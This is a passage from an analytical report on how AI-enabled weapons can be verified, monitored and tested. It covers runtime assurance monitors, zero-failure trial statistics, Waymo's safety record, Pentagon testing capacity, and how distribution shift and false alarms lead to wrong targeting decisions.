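The road-sign row is the most sobering for anyone who wants to put a classifier in a weapon. The best of the three networks labels 96% of German test signs correctly, yet no tool in the competition proved any case for any of the three, and the winning tool found label-changing alterations in 36 of the 45 cases. The indoor classifiers did much better, but the "tiny" camera movements in their cases are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a drone's camera moves between one frame and the next.

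Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small pictures into ten kinds of object. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value, labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and a tool could prove the label both correct and stable for 66.0%. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8/255, the two figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Few commanders would accept a seeker that mislabels four pictures in ten, even if its correct labels were harder to change.

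The vehicle-distance problem works around the missing definition in another way. A second network, the generator, draws the view from a car using five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four others that vary the surroundings. The tools then try to prove that the network under test estimates the distance correctly in every picture the generator would draw within a small range of those numbers. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, because the property is about the distance to a vehicle rather than individual pixels. But the proof now depends on what the generator can draw, and does not cover a vehicle under camouflage netting, for example, if the generator never draws one.

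The tools' answers may also be unreliable. One of the stronger entrants gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none and settled 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner. Its developers wrote it in two months, almost entirely with an AI coding assistant. In the longer term, the competition's organizers want tools to produce proofs that others can check, as with seL4.

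### Guarding a network with a monitor

Engineers who cannot prove enough about a learned component can limit what it does. A runtime monitor is a simpler, separately checked mechanism that watches the component and overrides it when it is about to cross a limit. In an aircraft, for example, the learned controller proposes an action, such as a steep turn. A fallback, written in ordinary code, performs one safe manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and pulling up. A switching rule repeatedly checks whether the fallback could still save the aircraft, and gives it control before recovery becomes impossible.

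Only the fallback, the switching rule and the sensors and actuators they depend on then need high assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that the mechanism does not depend on the main controller's internal workings. Developers can therefore retrain the controller without proving the monitor again. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls such monitors the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

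The idea has already saved pilots. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. Less than two years later, the pilot of a diving F-16 did not respond to an instructor shouting over the radio. The system predicted the crash, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system contains no machine learning. The unpredictable component in this case was the human pilot, but the same arrangement would work with a neural network in that role.

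Newer monitors intervene more gently. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that they flew on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing autonomous flight. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft's motion, a fallback manoeuvre and a limit in the form of a number that must not fall below zero. For a floor at 18,700 feet the limit is

h = altitude − 18,700 ≥ 0

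The monitor continually predicts what would happen if the fallback, a level turn through 180 degrees, began now, and notes the smallest margin along the way. It then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot notices nothing. As the predicted margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the fallback takes over completely.

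The prediction matters because an aircraft cannot stop at the boundary. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. If the aircraft is flying straight at the boundary, the monitor has to begin the turn somewhat farther away than that, because the aircraft also needs time to roll into the bank.

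Over five flights in September 2024, the monitor passed all 14 test points, which covered limits on altitude, position and g-force, while the pilot deliberately tried to exceed those limits. The measured g-force did overshoot its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft takes a moment to respond. The prediction also relied on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. A human flew the aircraft throughout, so the tests don't show how the monitor handles a neural network's mistakes. The evidence on that is weaker. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a monitor kept a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network clear of another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) worked out safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test of that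 kind, and its plan still included a human safety pilot on board who could take control at any time.

This method suits an altitude limit because an altimeter measures altitude, the limit is a number, and a known manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within it. For the requirement that a target be lawful, usually only the safe action is available, which is to hold fire. No instrument measures whether a man lying beside a vehicle is wounded, surrendering or taking aim, though the law of war may protect him in the first two cases and not in the third. The law also forbids attacks expected to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage, and that advantage depends on the commander's plan, which a camera cannot record. A monitor could use a second learned model to judge the scene, but that model would also lack a specification, and both models could fail together.

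A monitor can still enforce limits that a commander sets in advance, such as an area, a deadline, a maximum number of shots or a minimum distance from a listed hospital. These limits reduce the harm a wrong identification can do. The weapon may still mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle while operating within these limits, and the monitor will not prevent it from firing.

### Arguing from the evidence

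Proofs and monitors cover part of a weapon's behaviour, and trials have to provide the evidence for most of the rest. An assurance case combines all this evidence in one argument, which divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Safety engineers have long used such arguments for other hazardous systems.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposes a claims-based approach for the Pentagon. The top-level claim is that the system, when used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. For a drone that attacks armoured vehicles, the smaller claims might be that it finds them often enough in the terrain where the army will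 use it, that it rarely attacks anything else, that it never releases a weapon outside the approved area, and that its operators know when not to launch it. A proof and a monitor could support the claim about the approved area. The claims about finding vehicles and rarely attacking anything else need trials, and the claim about operators needs exercises with real operators.

The work has three phases. Developers first describe the mission and scope, including foreseeable misuse, and agree with reviewers on what evidence each claim will need. They then test the system, fix the problems they find and retest until the reviewers accept the top-level claim. Once the system is in the field, they monitor its performance and surroundings for changes and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

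A single argument is attractive partly because it can expose gaps between specialists' reviews. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without either checking whether a manipulated image could make it move dangerously.

The framework leaves the hardest decisions to its users. It sets no acceptable error rate and prescribes no test method. A system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the argument for it. Two programmes could therefore accept very different evidence for similar weapons. This flexibility is deliberate, since the framework has to fit a logistics tool as well as a missile, but it makes the quality of an accepted argument depend on the judgement of the people who reviewed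 it. The paper also acknowledges that practical use will require more detail.

Engineers can use all three methods together. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images, monitored the vehicle as it ran and set out the whole argument in a standard notation. Another case, a robot arm for removing space debris, shows that evidence from simulation can mislead. The arm's monitors detected the faults that researchers deliberately introduced, but trials with physical hardware exposed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

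### What data and renewed approval add to the cost

High assurance for written code has a rough price per line. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues describes the work a learned component needs but does not give costs for data, labelling or reassessment. The figures below therefore use assumed inputs to illustrate how the costs grow.

Labelled data specify much of what a learned component should do, as requirements do for written code. Suppose an army wants pictures of ten types of vehicle in four seasons, at five distances, from six angles and with four kinds of concealment. That makes 4,800 combinations, and 50 pictures of each would make 240,000 pictures. At one minute a picture, labelling takes 4,000 hours, a little over two person-years. At the $280,000 per person-year implied by the seL4 figures, it would cost about $640,000, and twice that if a second person labels every picture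 independently.

Labelling the pictures may well cost less than collecting them. Someone must first find or stage scenes such as an opponent's tanks in the snow, without the opponent's cooperation. Because the pictures are secret, the army also cannot use the cheap outside labour that commercial developers often use. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testing can require more data than it is feasible to collect. The job is also never finished, because the army in this example would need another 60,000 pictures if the opponent adopted a fifth kind of concealment.

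Each new batch of data leads to retraining, which can alter almost every weight. Testers have no traceability links to identify which earlier results still hold, so the safe course is to repeat all the tests before renewing approval.

The annual cost of reassessment depends mainly on how often the model is retrained. If a full reassessment takes five people four weeks, an army that retrains its model once a year needs 20 person-weeks for it, while one that retrains every four weeks needs 260. On the four-week schedule, each approval also arrives just as the next model is due.

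Armed forces want to move even faster. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, observes that armies buy hardware over decades, while AI models may need updates within hours. It recommends incremental certification, in which approval of a changed system builds on earlier evidence, but schedules the demonstration of this approach for 2027 to 2029.

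Where engineers have a specification, renewing approval can already take little work. A developer who retrained the ACAS Xu networks could rerun all 186 checks in at most six hours of computing, with hardly any human work. A monitor that guards a boundary needs no new proof if the aircraft and its sensors stay the same. Recognition takes more work because each new model needs fresh trials on pictures that were not in its training data.

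## How much testing would show that such a weapon is reliable?

About 300 live trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a weapon fails less than once in 100 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. An army could afford that many trials of a cheap drone, but the result would hold only for the software version tested and for conditions like those of the trials.

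### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a drone fails with probability *p* each time an army uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A drone that fails once in 100 uses has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials unscathed, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that it does better than that. Testers usually want enough trials that a drone with a failure probability of *p* or worse would survive them all at most 5% of the time:

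(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the number of trials needed is close to 3/*p*. The costs below assume that each trial destroys one $55,000 drone.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost of the drones |
|---|---|---|
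| 1 in 10 | 29 | $1.6 million |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $16 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $165 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $1.6 billion |

The relevant row of the table depends on the kind of failure. An army might accept a drone that misses one tank in ten, and 29 trials would be enough to show that level of reliability. It would probably want attacks on ambulances to be far rarer. Trials with ambulances may cost less than the table's figures, because a drone that correctly ignores an ambulance can often land and fly again. But the table leaves out the cost of ranges, targets and crews.

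Engineers call this result "95% confidence", meaning that a weapon that isn't reliable enough would pass the test at most 5% of the time. If 20 manufacturers each submitted a drone that fails once in 100 uses, about one would get through 299 trials without a failure by luck. The term is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the weapon is reliable enough.

Good weapons can also fail this test. A drone that fails once in 200 uses has half the failure rate allowed by the 1-in-100 requirement, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 75% chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 1,000 uses. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials to reach the same conclusion, or 628 if they allow two.

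### What the rule takes for granted

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that their conditions match those of real use, and that the system stays the same, but war undermines all three assumptions.

Trials are not independent when they share the conditions that decide the outcome. Suppose testers fly 300 drones, ten a day, and each day's ten flights have the same light, range and target. If each day's flights either all succeed or all fail, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and they can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

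Such failures have clustered in driverless taxis on public roads. On 18 May 2026, seven cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In a battlefield equivalent, a new kind of roadblock would send every drone in a sector toward the wrong vehicles on the same afternoon.

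Matching the conditions of real use means getting the proportions right as well as the list. Take a drone that fails once in 1,000 uses on clear ground and once in 20 in snow. If the army tests it only on clear ground and then flies 30% of its missions in snow, the failure rate in use is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016

or about 16 times what the trials suggested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that engineers had no method for converting a program's reliability in one environment into a prediction for another. In an open-ended environment the testers cannot even draw a fair sample, because nobody has a list of situations to draw from.

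An opponent can make this worse by deliberately changing the proportions. Suppose a certain pattern of netting always causes the drone to fail, but only one tank in 1,000 carries it. The drone would probably get through 299 trials without encountering the netting, and the failure rate established by those trials would be correct at the time. Once the opponent notices which tanks survive, it puts the netting on all of them, and the same drone becomes nearly useless.

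Often the drone does change, because its developers retrain the model. An army that retrained the model every four weeks and repeated the 299 trials each time would use up about $214 million worth of drones a year. Skipping the trials is risky even after a small repair, because Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They think the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards and observe no failure from it.

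### What aircraft and cars have taught

Engineers met these limits in civil aviation, where the requirements are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

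Butler and Finelli also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

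Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

They also worked out what a clean record is worth to someone with no other information about a program. If it has run for a time *t₀* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

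t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures, but only a 9% chance that the next 10,000 will be. Nearly the same odds apply when counting separate uses instead of hours. An army that has run 300 trials without a failure, and has no other evidence, has about even odds that the next 300 combat launches will all go well.

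Few weapons need to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion failure standard. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones because their users also need protection from the enemy, a need that favours sophisticated designs over simple ones. A looser requirement makes testing feasible but allows more failures. If an army launches 50,000 drones, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unintended engagement, it should expect about 50 such engagements.

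Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, since they too use learned components to interpret streets that nobody can fully describe in advance. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to them in *Driving to Safety*. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, which would take a hundred cars running day and night about 12.5 years. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. *Driving to Safety* concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

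Ten years later, Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. These miles do not satisfy the rule because they included at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them, according to a Tucson news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The human death rate includes crashes in which the other party was at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this crash too. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The French technology site Clubic notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo still has not driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

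The evidence is already strong for types of failure that happen more often. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. In Atlanta, Waymo needed only 5.4 million miles to show a statistically significant reduction in crashes with any injury. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But in Austin, according to Clubic, the cars in that study crashed 4% more often than human drivers did.

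Waymo's record therefore supports both the pessimism of 2016 and the case for learning from use. Waymo could not have collected this evidence before putting cars on the road, but it did collect it afterwards, while its software kept changing. An army would find that harder. Waymo knows how far its cars drive, has to report crashes to a regulator, and can compare them with police records of human crashes. A one-way attack drone destroys itself and its sensors on impact, and the people who could report what it hit may be behind enemy lines. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, its cities get hardly any snow, and no adversary keeps changing the road signs to cause crashes.

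### Getting more from fewer live trials

Simulation is the most obvious way to lower the cost of testing. If simulated attacks were as good as real ones, a million without a failure would rule out any failure rate above three in a million, at only the cost of computing. Looking back after almost two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very large numbers of tests feasible. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test set-up is sound and whether the program that marks each result as a pass or a fail is correct.

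For a weapon, the largest doubt is whether the simulator reproduces what the sensor would see. Suppose the drone would fail in 1 in 500 real situations because of something the simulator leaves out, such as smoke from burning tyres. Its true failure rate would then be at least 1 in 500, and even a billion simulations would not reveal those failures. To show that such situations are rarer than that, the army would need about 1,500 real scenes, by the same rule as before. A reconnaissance drone could record many of these without attacking anything, so combining simulation with recorded scenes is still much cheaper than live attacks. The debris-removing robot arm seemed to meet its requirements until researchers tried real hardware, which is a reason to include real scenes.

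Testers can also reduce the number of trials by concentrating on hard cases. Suppose snow, smoke and netting together make up 2% of real missions, and the army has good reason to think the drone fails only there. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the drone must fail in fewer than 5% of those cases, because 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 trials without a failure instead of 2,995, and $3.2 million worth of drones instead of $165 million.

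This greatly reduces the number of trials needed, but only if hard cases make up 2% of missions and the army has identified them correctly. If the opponent adopts netting and hard cases become 40% of missions, the same 59 trials support only the claim that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 50. Tests aimed at hard cases are therefore better at finding faults than at measuring how often the weapon will fail. To estimate that rate, an army still needs some trials chosen at random from the missions it expects to fly.

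Evidence from before the trials can count too. If an earlier version of the drone completed 2,000 trials without a failure, and the army thinks the two versions are alike enough to give those trials half credit, it needs 1,995 new trials instead of 2,995. No formula determines the right credit. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and comparing a neural network before and after retraining is at least as hard.

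A manufacturer's good record is only limited evidence that its next weapon will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but nowhere near enough for aviation's strictest requirements. Combining evidence could help more for weapons with looser requirements.

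Some of the remaining evidence can come from use. In staged fielding, an army starts where a failure would do little harm, for example against armoured vehicles in an area without civilians, and widens the operational envelope as uses without failures accumulate. Each use is also a trial under real conditions against a real opponent. But 3,000 attacks without failures in an empty valley don't show whether the drone can recognize an ambulance in a town, so the wider envelope still needs its own trials. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could enter service under less stringent requirements, provided that everyone treats this as a political decision about acceptable risk and doesn't claim that the technical evidence justifies it. Many of the people a weapon puts at risk have no part in that decision.

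It must also be possible to narrow the conditions in which the weapon is allowed to operate. Waymo's software could drive cars into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. After the cars entered construction zones in May, Waymo restricted freeway driving for about five weeks. An army in the middle of an offensive would find such a pause much harder to accept.

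Staged fielding depends on monitoring, which depends on good records. Pan and colleagues stress that calculating a failure rate requires a record of how much the system was used as well as a count of failures. Ten reported strikes on the wrong vehicle are a rate of 2% if there were 500 launches, but 0.02% if there were 50,000. If troops notice only half of the wrong strikes, the rate will look half as high as it is.

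Monitoring also detects a problem only after the harm has begun. If new camouflage raises the rate of wrong strikes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the first wrong strike after the change will take about 100 launches on average. The army would need 299 launches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A brigade that launches 300 drones a day would learn of the change within a day, but would make about three wrong strikes in that time. A unit that launches five a day might need two months.

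### The Pentagon's capacity to test

Someone has to decide which of this evidence is good enough. Contractors and programme offices test a US weapon during development, and then the test agency of the service that will use it tests it with ordinary troops. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress.

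These organizations built their methods around aircraft, missiles and ships. A committee of the US National Academies found in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the methods do not carry over directly to AI, and urged the Air Force to develop new ones as soon as possible. Except perhaps in secret programmes, the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, so its testers had little practice with it. The committee called "how much testing is enough" the fundamental question but gave no number. It expected the answer to vary with urgency, risk and the users' needs, and said that users would compare an AI system with whatever they had before. That can be an easier standard to meet than a fixed level of reliability, provided someone has measured how often the old method fails.

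Two years later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) addressed the practical obstacles in *Safe and Effective* (2025). The report recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise examine a weapon without knowing that it contains a learned component. It also recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of opponents. This would spare each programme the cost of building its own simulator. But an error in the common simulator could mislead every programme at once, so validating it would be the expensive part of the recommendation.

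Another CNAS proposal could make live trials cheaper. Test-safety rules written for crewed aircraft assume that a failure may kill the crew. Drones without crews pose different risks, and CNAS suggests that adapting the rules to those risks would make tests more efficient. A range that could safely fly 30 drones a day would finish 299 trials in ten days, although the testers would still have to vary the conditions enough for the trials to count as independent.

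Two months after CNAS published these recommendations, the Pentagon cut its capacity to check test results. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The office has continued to report, and its critical assessment of the F-35's software covers the months after the cut. But the smaller staff now has to review a growing number of AI-enabled weapons. For each one, besides the pass rate, reviewers have to check whether trials that look separate shared the same conditions, who chose the scenes, and whether the model in the field is still the one the testers saw.

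### Testing AI agents

The rule is even harder to apply to the newest command systems. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing which sources to consult and which software tools to use. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

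*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and identifies eight assumptions on which they rely. All eight hold less well for AI agents. The review identifies weaknesses in using test results to predict how agents will perform in the field, but it includes no trials of an actual command system and so doesn't measure how often they fail.

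One difficulty is that testers have to judge a whole sequence of steps. An agent that takes 20 steps with five options at each could follow about 95 trillion different paths. Testers can sample these paths rather than list them all, but only if they can divide them into groups that a sample can represent. This is hard when each step's output becomes the next step's input, because a small early difference can lead to a different recommendation.

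Richard and colleagues also point out that an agent that retains information is a different test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. A drone's developers know when they have retrained its model, but an agent can change without any event that would prompt new tests.

They still think that narrow claims about agents can be supported once the methods for testing them mature. For example, testers might show that an agent working in one sector with six named sources never proposes a target whose reported position is more than ten minutes old. That is more realistic than showing that the agent "gives commanders sound advice", which testers probably cannot do. A runtime monitor could enforce the ten-minute limit, and testers could measure how much the agent's proposals vary when they give it the same situation a hundred times.

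Where no test can supply the evidence, Richard and colleagues propose making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and setting conditions under which the approval expires. It might expire, for example, when the agent gains a new data source or has accumulated a month of memories. Commanders would then have to stop using a system their staff had come to rely on, possibly in the middle of a campaign, until testers re-examined it.

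## How do unforeseen conditions produce wrong targeting decisions?

A learned model outputs a label for every image it receives, even one unlike anything in its training data. When conditions change, it may label the wrong object as a target, often with high confidence, and the attack can then proceed against that object without any further error. In other cases, the label is correct, but people or software misinterpret it later in the attack.

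### When the scene differs from the training data

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that worked well until its input data changed. It had learned from a sensor that saw a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program was right about 25% of the time but rated its confidence at 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. Because both the angle and the number of missiles had changed, it is unclear from this result which change caused more of the errors.

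Such a difference between training data and the data a model receives in use is called a distribution shift. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains its effect by comparing training to fitting a curve through points. The curve is close to the truth where there are many points, but can be far from it where there are none. For example, suppose the true relation is y = x² and all the training examples lie between 0 and 1. The straight line y = x fits them with an error of at most 0.25. At x = 10, the line gives 10 instead of 100, and nothing in the formula shows that this answer is less accurate than the others.

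Maven's models faced several such shifts as the Pentagon moved them between regions. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who published a history of Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that models good enough for deserts failed in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they missed objects in the snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so officers could not use them to judge whether a strike had worked. If a model labels a wreck as a working tank, officers could strike it again and hit anyone who has come to help the crew.

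Some of the figures below come from The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), and others come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, as relayed by Military Times.

| System and conditions | Share correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force program, new sensor and angle | About 25% | *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* |
| Maven models, Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
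| Maven models, Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Maven models, Ukraine before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Maven overall, 2024 report | About 60% | Military Times |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility, 2024 report | Below 30% | Military Times |
| Human analysts, 2024 report | 84% | Military Times |

These percentages may not all measure the same thing, because "accuracy" can mean either the share of real objects a model finds or the share of its labels that are correct. Manson says the Maven team struggled to test its models, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The gap between Maven and the analysts is therefore less certain than the drop after each move to a new region.

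In Ukraine, detection scores began to recover after the Maven team collected satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and its contractors retrained the models. But retraining took time, and an army that counts on AI for speed needs it most in the opening days of a war. In 2023, the Pentagon began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships for a possible conflict with China. Its software can now recognize a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says accuracy is still below what anyone would want. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

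Developers of self-driving cars can usually fill gaps in their training data by collecting more pictures of pedestrians and street lights. Armed forces have vast amounts of overhead imagery, but few pictures of an opponent's missiles from other angles. They partly make up for this with synthetic images, which help only with conditions that somebody thought to include.

### Shortcuts and misplaced confidence

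A model can also score well for the wrong reason, because training strengthens its reliance on any feature that predicts the labels. If 95% of an army's tank pictures show churned mud and hardly any of its truck pictures do, a model that detects mud will label about 95% of the tanks correctly. It will do just as well on test pictures from the same collection. In use, it may miss a tank on a paved road and label a tractor in a muddy field as a tank.

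In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts a test described to him by a DARPA official. Engineers spent six days training a robot's detection software while a squad of marines walked around it. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind the branches of a fir tree. The software had learned to recognise walking marines rather than people in general. An armed sentry relying on it would have held its fire as eight attackers approached. This is one official's recollection of a single trial, so it can't establish a general failure rate.

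Testers can search for shortcuts by changing one feature at a time. They might paste the same tank onto a road, snow and grass, or delete the tank and leave the mud. This method finds only the shortcuts they think to test for, and few engineers would have thought to test the cardboard box.

A confidence score is a poor safeguard against such mistakes because of how the software calculates it. A typical model gives each label a raw score and then converts the scores into percentages. With two labels, launcher and truck, the conversion is

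confidence in "launcher" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where *a* and *b* are the raw scores for launcher and truck. If *a* is 3.0 and *b* is 0.8, the confidence is 90%. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores. A hay wagon might produce the same two scores, and the model would still be 90% confident in "launcher", because the formula must divide 100% between two labels and has no place for "neither".

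Developers can calibrate these percentages so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. But they calibrate on the data they have, and under new conditions the calibration may fail along with the model. If that happens, a confidence threshold gives little protection. If a drone attacked whenever its confidence exceeded 85%, and its model behaved like the Air Force program, the threshold would block few answers and about three in four attacks would target the wrong object.

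Developers can get better warnings by running several models and treating disagreement as a sign of trouble, or by measuring how far a new picture lies from the training data. Stadelmann and colleagues note that such methods often require much more computing and specialist skill, and that many existing systems lack them. The methods also cannot catch every confident mistake. Opponents can cause such mistakes deliberately, but a change of season can also cause them.

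### Why most alerts can be false

Even a model that performs exactly as it did in tests can produce mostly false alerts if real targets are rare. For example, a drone might survey a town containing 1,000 objects, 10 of them military. If its model detects 90% of military objects and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, it will correctly flag 9 military objects and wrongly flag about 50 civilian ones (5% of 990), so only about 15% of its alerts will be right.

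The general formula is

share of alerts that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where *p* is the share of objects that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. In an enemy column where half of the 1,000 objects are military, the same model would give 450 true alerts and 25 false ones, so about 95% would be right. An army that tested it on such columns and then sent it over the town would see the alerts become unreliable, although the model recognized each kind of object as well as before.

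Fixing this by improving the model is hard. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for nine in ten alerts in the town to be right. A second sensor with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent. About 8 true alerts and 2.5 false ones would pass both checks, so 77% would be right. But if the outline of a water tanker triggers false alarms in both sensors, the second sensor doesn't help.

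Checking the same object repeatedly can raise or lower the risk of a wrong attack, depending on how many alerts the weapon requires. Stadelmann and colleagues calculate that a model with a 5% error rate per picture has a 78.5% chance of making at least one error over 30 pictures (1 − 0.95³⁰). They made the calculation for industrial inspection, but it also applies to a drone that watches a civilian truck and attacks at the first alert. If the drone attacked only after alerts in most of the pictures, random errors would almost never cause an attack. An error caused by the truck's shape still could, because it would recur across the pictures.

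A high share of correct answers can hide these errors. In the town, the model is right about 95% of the time because it correctly ignores some 940 civilian objects. A program that never raised an alert would be right 99% of the time but find no targets. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models to Assure Reliable and Safe Systems*, a 2024 paper by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues on US Army research, therefore recommends a safety score that weights hits, misses and false alarms by their consequences.

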